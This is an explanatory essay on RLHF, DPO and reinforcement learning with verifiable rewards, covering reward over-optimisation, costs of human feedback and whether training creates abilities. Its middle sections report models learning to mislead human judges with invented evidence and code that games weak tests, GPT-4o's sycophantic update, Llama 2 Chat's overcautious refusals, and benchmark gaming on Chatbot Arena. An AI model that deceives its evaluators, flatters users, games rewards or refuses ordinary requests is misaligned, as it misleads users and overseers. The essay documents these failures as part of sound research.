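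Wei and colleagues also tried giving the model half a point for admitting it didn't know the answer. When the model could consult documents, wrong answers on one set of questions fell from 19% to 16%, but right answers also fell, from 57% to 51%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a better tradeoff, in which moderate rewards for "I don't know" greatly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

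These results support the first half of the third premise and weaken the second half. The models needed a signal about what is good, but it came from checking answers against known correct ones. No one had to say which of two answers they preferred, and a developer could set how heavily mistakes were penalized with a single number. Compared with no further training, RLHF did slightly worse on wrong answers and much worse on right ones.

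That result comes from only one version of RLHF on one small model, and RLHF did reduce errors on one of the four sets of questions. But Schulman had given two reasons to expect problems. A ranking shows which answer is better but not by how much, and people judging answers often lack the information to check them, so they tend to reward what sounds convincing.

Training with comparisons can work better if something other than a person's impression decides which answer wins. In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, the pseudonymous kalomaze had an 8-billion-parameter model answer questions about real and invented researchers. Answers that expressed doubt won for the invented researchers and confident answers won for the real ones, so no one had to judge them. After a few hundred training steps, the model more often questioned whether the invented people existed. An earlier attempt,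 with an uneven mix of questions and no limit on the reward, had also taught it to deny knowing real people. The experiment was small, but it shows that Bradley-Terry training, which uses such comparisons, doesn't depend on human taste.

Goldberg also foresaw that training can't reward a model for saying "I don't know" if the model never says it, which is the same problem as with the one-in-a-million answer above. Goldberg's solution was to start with some imitation, so that the model says it at least occasionally, and then use reinforcement learning to teach it when to say it. kalomaze did something similar when making the comparisons, by putting a hidden note before the model's answer to bring out doubt and removing the note before training.

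### Useful models and able models

The best-known evidence for RLHF is still the InstructGPT experiment of 2022. Contractors wrote or helped write about 13,000 example prompts and answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. They then trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts and used another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

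GPT-3 continued text, while the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with human feedback, did what people asked despite being more than a hundred times smaller. This shows how little of GPT-3's ability its users were getting. The smaller model had far less room to store facts, and the training did not make it more knowledgeable. On TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite popular false beliefs, the larger InstructGPT models beat GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size.

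RLHF initially reduced some abilities. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reversed much of the loss by mixing ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning, without reducing people's preference for the model's answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after it. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining.

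Comparing GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice exam questions is fair to the base model, because the format makes clear what kind of answer should follow. But these questions do not test abilities that appear only in longer work, such as following an instruction throughout an essay or finding an error in one's own program. The comparison also covers only RLHF as OpenAI practised it in early 2023, before reinforcement learning took up a large share of training. It shows that this RLHF added almost nothing to GPT-4's knowledge of exam subjects, but it provides very little evidence about what more reinforcement learning could do.

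On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF brought a large improvement. When asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, GPT-4 chose "yes" over the familiar saying that you can't. A base model's training text may well include the fact that old dogs can learn, but the saying is the more likely continuation. This is the same reweighting as in the worked example, where the right answer was already available and training made it more common.

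Before RLHF, GPT-4's confidence in a multiple-choice answer closely matched its chance of being right, but afterwards the match was much worse. The exam average does not measure this change. We would expect it from the formula, because multiplying a probability by e^(reward/β) makes it depend on what people like as well as on how often an answer is true.

### Whether developers could do without RLHF

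A better prompt gave GPT-3 part of the benefit of human feedback without any further training, though far from all of it. Two members of the InstructGPT team each spent an hour looking for a prompt that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the better prompt became a baseline. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with this prompt 71% of the time.

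Training a model to imitate example answers recovers more of what human feedback adds. Lambert quotes LIMA, a 2023 project that fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, as claiming that models learn almost everything in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches them which format to use. The choice of examples matters a lot. When the InstructGPT team fine-tuned GPT-3 on large public collections of language tasks, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to the resulting models' answers almost four times out of five. Those collections consisted mostly of tasks with short answers that were easy to grade, while customers mostly wanted help with writing and ideas.

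In 2026 Kaplan and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 15,000 instructions and answers. A larger model, used as a judge, chose its answers 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8% before training. With the added penalty for departing from earlier predictions, this rose to 52.3%, and the model lost fewer facts. So a small amount of imitation is enough to turn a base model into a usable assistant. But imitation didn't match RLHF in the one large comparison, where people preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over the version of GPT-3 trained only on the contractors' examples.

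Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the human comparisons and drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the optimum and solved it for the reward:

reward = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + β × ln Z

Z is impractical to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z cancels. In the worked example, ln(0.60/0.20) is about 1.10 and ln(0.29/0.70) is about −0.90. The difference is 2, exactly the gap between the two rewards. A developer can therefore put these logarithms straight into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model on pairs of answers:

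loss = −ln σ(β ln(new/old for the preferred answer) − β ln(new/old for the other answer))

Here σ(d) is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), the Bradley-Terry probability that an answer is preferred when it scores d higher than the other. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, and the update is largest when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It matched or beat RLHF at summarising and at answering single questions, and did better at controlling whether text was positive or negative. DPO dominated open models in 2024. Lambert, who has used it to build several open models, was more reserved in 2026, estimating that it achieves roughly 80% or more of the final performance, at far lower cost and with far simpler software. One likely reason for the gap is that DPO usually learns from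 a fixed set of pairs, while RLHF keeps scoring the model's latest answers and so can penalise mistakes that appear only during training.

Developers can also use human judgment before post-training. Ouyang and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which researchers wrote a list of offensive phrases and removed documents from the pretraining text if a language model assigned a high probability to those phrases coming next. The resulting model wrote less harmful text but was slightly worse at predicting language.

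Removing bad text from the training data has a drawback that RLHF avoids. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but shouldn't make them. A model that has never read bad code can't understand those mistakes. Labelling the bad documents instead of removing them would avoid this problem, but a person or a trained model would have to judge them, and the language model still wouldn't learn from its own mistakes.

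By 2026, developers had good substitutes for the reinforcement learning in RLHF, and for facts, mathematics and code they also had substitutes for the human feedback. But they still used preferences. Tülu 3, from 2024, was trained on about a million preference comparisons, roughly ten times as many as InstructGPT, and then with RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. Lambert says work on human preferences continues, but more slowly and outside the industry's main focus.

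Human raters are hardest to replace where nobody can write down a correct answer. For example, whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone depends on how people take it. A model can make that judgment in their place, but it must first learn from people what they find comforting.

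## The costs and limits of human feedback

The argument's last premise is that human feedback is costly and limited, so progress that depends on it must be slow or bounded. Cost and limits need separate tests because money can buy more comparisons, but it can't fix a reward model that scores the wrong thing or a judge who can't spot an error.

### What comparisons cost

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. A year later, Meta collected about a million comparisons for Llama 2. Estimates of what the comparisons cost are not firm and differ widely. *The Economics of Alignment*, a blog post, values them at $0.67 each, or $670,000 in all, excluding management and quality checks. A podcast summary by Summify puts the cost at $6–8 million, more than the $3–6 million it gives for Llama 2's computing.

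That would not be true of a leading model today, because training runs have become so expensive. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 to put the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's. A million comparisons at $8 each would add less than 3% to the cost of a $300 million run.

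Expert work can cost far more than the computing used in training. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, assume $100 for each problem and answer that a person prepares. At that price, the 140,000 training problems for the reasoning model MiniMax-M1 would have cost $14 million, or 28 times the $500,000 its developers spent on computing. They also estimate that labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the cost of running the computers that trained that year's top models.

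Both ratios are probably too high. The $500,000 covers only reinforcement learning, not the earlier pretraining, and MiniMax may have got many of its problems from other models instead of from people. The ratio of 3.1 compares the labelling companies' revenue from all their customers with the cost of six models' final training runs, excluding experiments and staff. Much of the money also buys problems whose answers a program can check. Developers would still need to buy those if they gave up RLHF, so this spending is a cost of human expertise more than of human feedback.

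Delay can be a bigger problem than price. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a small preference-data contract that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. Buyers often throw out much of the first batches while they and the supplier work out what they want. They also have to book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead. The comparisons should be between answers from the current model or a close relative, so late data may come from a model the team has already replaced. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model. For these reasons many new teams skip human data, though companies that can fund a frontier training run can afford the waste.

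### Optimising an imperfect score

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a more basic objection in August 2024, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog. He called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it scores how much people tend to like an answer, not whether the answer solves the problem. A program learning Go is rewarded for winning, which is exactly what its developers want, whereas RLHF rewards a language model for answers that look good. If training goes on too long, the language model learns to produce answers that score well without being good.

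Karpathy doubted that anyone could easily supply a true reward for open-ended tasks such as summarising an article, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. Jokes are a matter of taste, but code translation is the easiest of the three to check because a program can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

A reward model also has to combine everyone's preferences into a single score for each answer. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these comparisons would score the answers equally and predict a 50% chance of either answer being preferred in each pair. Lambert adds in *Lecture 8* that people's preferences shift over time and depend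 on how the choice is presented. These problems are serious for poems and political questions but minor where nearly everyone agrees.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising an imperfect score goes wrong. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models learned from most of those labels, and a language model then trained against the smaller ones. The researchers could score its answers both ways. The small model's score kept climbing, while the large model's score, which counted as the truth, rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

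true reward = d(a − b ln d)

Here d is the distance from the starting model, and d² is the divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability), which the RLHF penalty keeps small. The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it.

The curve peaks where its slope, a − b ln d − b, is zero, which happens at

d = e^(a/b − 1)

The true reward at its peak is b times the value of d there. It falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true reward peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5 and returns to zero when d is 12.2. Lowering b to 0.3 moves the peak out to d = 10.3 and raises it to 3.1. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a lower b and nearly the same a, so a better reward model moves the peak further out and raises it.

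Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. It was more surprising that a language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, and that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model worked only like stopping training early. The penalty didn't improve true quality at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

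DPO has the same problem even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula fitted well, but a simple parabola in d did too, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

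Developers can avoid much of this by training in rounds. They stop near the peak, collect comparisons of the improved model's answers, train a new reward model and start again. An extension of the formula by Gao and colleagues implies that k rounds would give k times the gain of one round if every round worked as well as the first, though they expect this relationship to break down after some number of rounds. Llama 2's developers collected their data in 14 stages.

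Stopping near the peak requires knowing where it is. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes how Anthropic split the preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained the language model against only one of them. When the two reward models' scores diverge, the language model has begun to exploit the quirks of the one it trained against. But if raters consistently make the same mistake, both halves will contain it, and the two scores will keep rising together.

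### How much more comparisons help

Suppose a developer has plenty of money and simply buys more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this can achieve. In their idealised setting, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the divergence the developer allows, σ is how much the quality of possible answers varies, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to the prompt.

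The bound grows slowly because the comparisons only help to pick the best of the answers they cover, and the best of a much larger set is only a little better. The best of 100 random draws from a bell curve averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages 3.9. If p is 1 and K is large enough not to matter, going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million raises the bound by about 16%. To use the extra comparisons, the developer should also let the model move a little further, by about 4.6 nats of divergence, but moving it much further would only cause over-optimisation.

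Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human judge. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest reward models, ln M fitted about as well, but the gain grows very slowly under either formula. The pattern persisted when the researchers made the labels noisy enough that a third of them contradicted the judge's scores.

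This supports the fourth premise better than anything about prices does, because a developer can't overcome it by spending more. But the support is weaker than it looks. The bound assumes that someone picks all the pairs in advance, whereas a developer who works in rounds compares answers that are already better than before. The slow growth also isn't specific to human feedback, since the judge in these experiments was a model.

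### Answers that fool their judges

Gao and Aouad each treat the judge as always right in their experiments. But human judges make mistakes, and a model can learn during training to produce the answers they misjudge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect under ordinary conditions, without telling or encouraging the models to deceive anyone.

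The researchers used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the second, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs, and ten computing or electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. They could run the programs and write their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

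The reading model was trained against two reward models, one built from people's judgments of answers to this kind of question and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. The table compares people's judgments before and after training. Its last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were mistaken | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
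|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The models hardly became more accurate. In the first row, people did worse than chance. The judges still made an effort. The reading judges used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

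Before training, the reading model sometimes invented nonsensical evidence, and it might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the judges had to rely on their own tests, which its programs often passed. One of these programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

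People may still recognise better answers than they can write, but these results show that they got worse at it because the model had been trained to score well on judgments like theirs.

Giving raters more time might help, but perhaps not enough. People with no time limit made the judgments behind the first row's reward, yet the trained model still misled judges who had a time limit. In the most hopeful result, models trained on whether their answers were correct became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make a model misleading. But this remedy only works on questions with known answers, and a developer doesn't need human judges for those.

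The programming result also shows a weakness in some alternatives to human feedback. The reward came from a program that ran the two easiest tests for each problem, a setup Wen and colleagues chose to imitate the students' habits. A weak automatic check can therefore teach a model to fool people, just as careless human feedback can. The models were small by current standards, and judges worked under time pressure in both tasks, so the error rates may not hold for newer systems or for experts with more time.

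### Flattery

People can also reward a bad answer because they enjoy it, even if it hasn't deceived them about any fact. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised and agreed with users excessively. When one user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this incredibly powerful. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later.

Lambert, drawing on OpenAI's own report, traces the update's flattery to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward outweighed the ones OpenAI mainly relied on. Lambert suspects that reinforcement learning mostly increases whichever reward is easiest to increase, and agreeing with people is an easy way to please them. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and trial users preferred it to the previous version. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery that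 could have confirmed their suspicion.

In this case, collecting more of the same feedback would have made things worse, since the people giving it liked the result. But expert testers noticed the fault before release, and the public noticed it afterward. OpenAI's mistake was to give the feedback too much weight and the testers' judgment too little. Lambert mentions a possible safeguard, inspired by John Schulman, in which the answers are judged by someone other than the prompt's author, who has less reason to enjoy the flattery. This makes long conversations impractical, because the author has to wait for the other person's verdict before each reply.

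Companies can also exploit people's tastes on purpose. In the same month, Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on Chatbot Arena. The ranked version was an experimental one that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. When the site later ranked the version Meta had released, it placed far lower.

### Lost variety, calibration and prediction

Even accurate human feedback can make a model worse at predicting text. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions that had been through RLHF, including Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2. The RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting the next token on nine collections of text, even on conversations with assistants, the kind of text they had been trained to produce.

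Some of this loss is unavoidable. In the worked example of RLHF above, training raised the share of right answers from 20% to 60%. If the training text contains the right answer only 20% of the time, the new model will predict that text worse, by about 0.40 nats per answer. This loss measures how far the behavior its developers wanted is from what people typically write.

More surprisingly, the RLHF models still predicted text less well than the base models after Li and colleagues trained both further on each kind of text. They propose that a model writing a long, coherent answer benefits from making its own next steps predictable, while a model predicting other people's writing has to stay uncertain about what comes next. If so, some trade-off between acting and predicting would remain however well developers trained the model.

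The models' answers were clearly less varied after RLHF. Li and colleagues gave the models 80 short prompts and collected 100 answers to each. After RLHF, the most common run of about ten words appeared in 60 of the 100 answers on average, and many answers used the same phrases in the same order. During writing, the RLHF models assigned the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models.

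*Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, an essay on Gwern's website, argues that this misleads people about what models can do. It says that ChatGPT turned nearly every poem into rhyme, and that GPT-3's fiction from 2020 still reads well even though GPT-4 is far better at programming. The essay gives examples rather than measurements, but the repeated phrases that Li and colleagues counted are the kind of thing it describes.

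RLHF also made GPT-4's confidence less reliable. For example, suppose a base model gives an answer a 70% probability, and such answers are right 70% of the time. If people prefer that answer to the alternative by one point of reward, training with β = 1 raises its probability to 86%, but such answers are still right only 70% of the time.

Some of these problems are less common in newer models. In 2023, the developers of the Chinese model Qwen reported that DPO made people like its answers more but lowered its benchmark scores. By contrast, Lambert lists several later open models, including Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, whose scores on a broad range of tests rose with preference training. Complaints about refusals such as Llama 2 Chat's, which declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, also faded quickly. So RLHF no longer has to reduce a model's skills. Test scores reveal little about variety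 or calibration, though, because a mathematics test doesn't penalise a model for giving everyone the same answer or for being too sure of it. *Predicting vs. Acting* measured models from 2023 and 2024, so its results can't show how much variety the models of late 2026 have lost.

These side effects support the fourth premise less strongly than over-optimisation does, because a developer still has the base model after RLHF and can use it for varied writing or well-calibrated predictions. Li and colleagues suggest building systems that use whichever kind of model suits the task.

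### Replacing the human judge

A language model can compare two answers in seconds and, by all accounts, for much less than a person charges. *The Economics of Alignment* estimates that human comparisons cost eleven times as much. *Ch12. Synthetic Data*, a set of notes on Lambert's book, gives a price of less than a cent per judgment for a model and $1–10 for a person. Using models as judges therefore largely removes the problems of price and delay. It may not improve a single round of training much, since a hundred times more comparisons produces only a small gain, but it lets developers collect new comparisons whenever the model being trained changes.

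Judge models don't remove over-optimisation, because they are also proxies for what people want. A chapter summary from Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, gives the rule of thumb that human judgments have high noise and low bias, while AI judgments have low noise and high bias. Averaging many judgments reduces noise. If eleven people each have a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But if a judge model always favours longer answers, asking it eleven times only repeats the mistake, and reinforcement learning will exploit it.

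AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges chatbots' answers, had this problem. In April 2024, researchers reported that a model with 7 billion parameters had beaten GPT-4 on it, a result that Lambert says doesn't hold up in real use. Long answers raised scores so much that AlpacaEval's developers added a correction for length. Human raters also tend to prefer longer answers, so an AI judge that has learned from people may have picked up the preference from them.

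A judge doesn't always need to be as capable as the model it trains. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) wanted a fluent assistant in Norwegian, for which no one had written a set of example answers. They took a model pretrained on Norwegian text, trained it briefly on 1,000 English conversations, and then trained it on its own Norwegian answers, using scores from a judge model that was less than fluent in Norwegian. In a comparison by five native speakers, the resulting model came out as more fluent than a version trained to imitate machine-translated answers.

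The pretrained model already wrote good Norwegian, and the judge only had to understand the answers well enough to tell which were helpful. The process still involved human work, because the judge also had an English reference answer for every prompt. These answers came from No Robots, a dataset that Lambert's former team at the company Hugging Face had paid people to write.

Written rules can make a judge's standards more explicit. In Constitutional AI, an early large-scale use of AI feedback, a model follows a list of principles when it revises answers and when it chooses between them. Developers have since extended this to rubrics, which set out separate criteria for each prompt. The criteria for a summary might be that it includes the main finding, gets the figures right and stays under 200 words, and a model then checks them one by one. Rubrics make it possible to train on some of Karpathy's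 open-ended tasks, and specific criteria are harder to satisfy with a pleasing style alone. But someone still has to choose the criteria, and a model can learn to meet all of them while writing text that readers don't want.

Models can also help people judge instead of replacing them. They can break a task into parts, write extra tests, point out errors or argue against each other in front of a human judge. These methods are meant to address the weakness that Wen and colleagues measured, but as of 2024, most studies of them hadn't included subtle, misleading errors. Coding companies have since built similar checks into training. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Composer 2.5 model partly by having a model check attempts at programming tasks against a list of common bugs, so the check is limited to bugs that someone has thought to list.

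According to Lambert, as of 2026 AI has replaced human data more in some uses than in others. Models now write better example answers than most people can, at any scale. Academic studies find that AI preference comparisons work about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. People still write the benchmarks and determine the correct answers, because on the hardest problems a judge model is likely to make the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

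## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out existing ones

The argument about human feedback leaves out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. If RLVR can give a model new abilities, progress can continue after text prediction stops helping, at least in subjects where a program can tell whether an answer is correct. But if RLVR only makes a model reliable at things its base version could already do occasionally, pretraining would still set the limit, and RLVR would bring models closer to it. Researchers have been testing both possibilities since early 2025, and their results seem to conflict.

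### One update, step by step

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early and unusually detailed public account of RLVR in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each update has four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning.
2. A program checks every answer. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. (A second reward, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, is left out here.)
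3. The training software compares each reward with the average of the group:

   advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

4. It then makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on the size of each change keeps the training stable.

If four of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success strongly. If all 16 are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

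DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero directly from a base model, with no examples of good reasoning to imitate. Training took 10,400 updates, each covering 32 questions with about 16 answers per question. A program therefore graded about 5.3 million answers, several times the number of human comparisons used to train Llama 2.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. (According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the first version of DeepSeek's report gave 71.0%.) Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%, far above the average human contestant's. The model's answers also grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches. Part of the improvement came from allowing longer answers, as both accuracy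 and length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in training.

DeepSeek avoided reward models for these subjects because it had seen language models exploit them, so R1-Zero's gains in mathematics did not depend on human preferences. It did use reward models to make R1, the finished assistant, more helpful and less harmful. But it added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage, because longer training with them risked over-optimisation.

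Accuracy alone can't show whether R1-Zero gained a new ability. A base model that scores 15.6% might solve about five of the 30 contest problems every time, or solve every problem about one time in six. In the second case, training could produce a large gain just by making correct answers more common.

### What many tries reveal

To tell these cases apart, researchers let a model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in k tries, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

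Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each try. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@64, the chance of solving a given problem at least once in 64 tries, is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%. A trained model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@64 of 80%. The base model overtakes it at 32 tries. The trained model is far more useful, but only the base model can solve the other 20% of the problems.

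If training only makes existing answers more common, the base model should catch up when it gets enough tries. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should keep its lead, at least on some problems. Running exactly k tries gives a noisy result, so researchers usually draw a larger number of answers, n, and count the correct ones, c. The chance that k answers picked at random from those n include a correct one is

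pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. They then average this over all the problems.

### The evidence for elicitation

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with few tries, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models caught up and then overtook them. The table gives results for one 7-billion-parameter model at different points in training, on competition problems that were not in its RLVR training set.

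| Updates | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues found little difference among six reinforcement learning algorithms. With each one, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so even if the base model does set a ceiling, these methods were far from reaching it.

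One objection is that a base model can get an answer right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems if given 1,024 tries at each. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that were easy to guess, then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

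*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) takes the objection further by counting a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. It reports that, by this measure, RLVR improves results at every value of k. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as solving a problem. Lucky guesses probably inflate the base models' scores in mathematics, but they can't easily explain the results for code.

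Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned a high average probability per token to the trained model's answers, which they take as evidence that the base model could have written those answers itself. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a high average can hide one very unlikely step. Suppose a 1,000-token answer depends on a step to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That step adds only 0.014 nats to the average loss per token. If the answer also restates the question, those easily predicted tokens could lower the average by more than that.

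The clearest case of reinforcement learning bringing out an existing ability comes from easier problems. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) picked out 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right after training but had got wrong before it when always choosing the most likely next token. The base model then answered each problem 64 times, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. It was right on 23.5% of single tries, and it solved 78% of the problems within eight tries and all 29 within 64.

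The base model succeeded in almost one try in four, so these problems were well within its reach. Training made it more reliable on them, but this result is weak evidence about problems the base model almost never solves.

Du and colleagues also examined how a similar model's internal activity changed during training. The features that changed most were linked to layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around a final answer. When they strengthened these features in the base model, without training it, the share of answers that were both right and properly formatted rose from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Much of the apparent improvement in mathematics was therefore better formatting. But when they continued training for another 2,000 updates, the model's accuracy regardless of formatting rose from 30% to 41%, so longer training did improve its mathematics.

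Two other studies help explain why trained models lose some of the base model's range. In four comparisons of 300 questions each, *Reachability Is Not Realization* (2026) found that trained models answered 11 to 68 questions that the base model had got wrong in normal use, though the base model could reach all of those answers within 200 tries. The trained models also lost 6 to 24 answers that the base model had given. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) traces lost variety in arithmetic problems to the start of the solution. Training made models less likely to begin an alternative route, but they could still do the arithmetic needed to finish one.

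### Whether zero probability sets a limit

Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, give a formal argument that reinforcement learning can't add abilities. They make it about RLHF, which they treat as including RLVR:

1. A model has the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a probability other than zero.
2. Reinforcement learning multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward.
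3. Zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.
4. Training therefore can't give a model a capacity that its base model lacked.

The conclusion follows, but it rules almost nothing out. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, point out that the function language models use to compute probabilities, called softmax, gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite text is therefore possible. A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of writing a particular 20-token answer. By the definition above, it has the capacity to answer any question whose answer fits in 20 tokens. (Some software does set very small probabilities to zero when it generates text, but that is a setting and not a property of the model.)

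The argument is more useful if we assume the model's chance of solving a problem is too small to find, rather than zero. RLVR, like RLHF, can reinforce only answers that the model writes. DeepSeek went through its questions 1.6 times, and the model wrote 16 answers each time, or about 26 per question. If it could solve a problem only once in a million tries, the chance of a success in those 26 would be about one in 40,000. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that the problems that most need new reasoning therefore give a model nothing to learn from.

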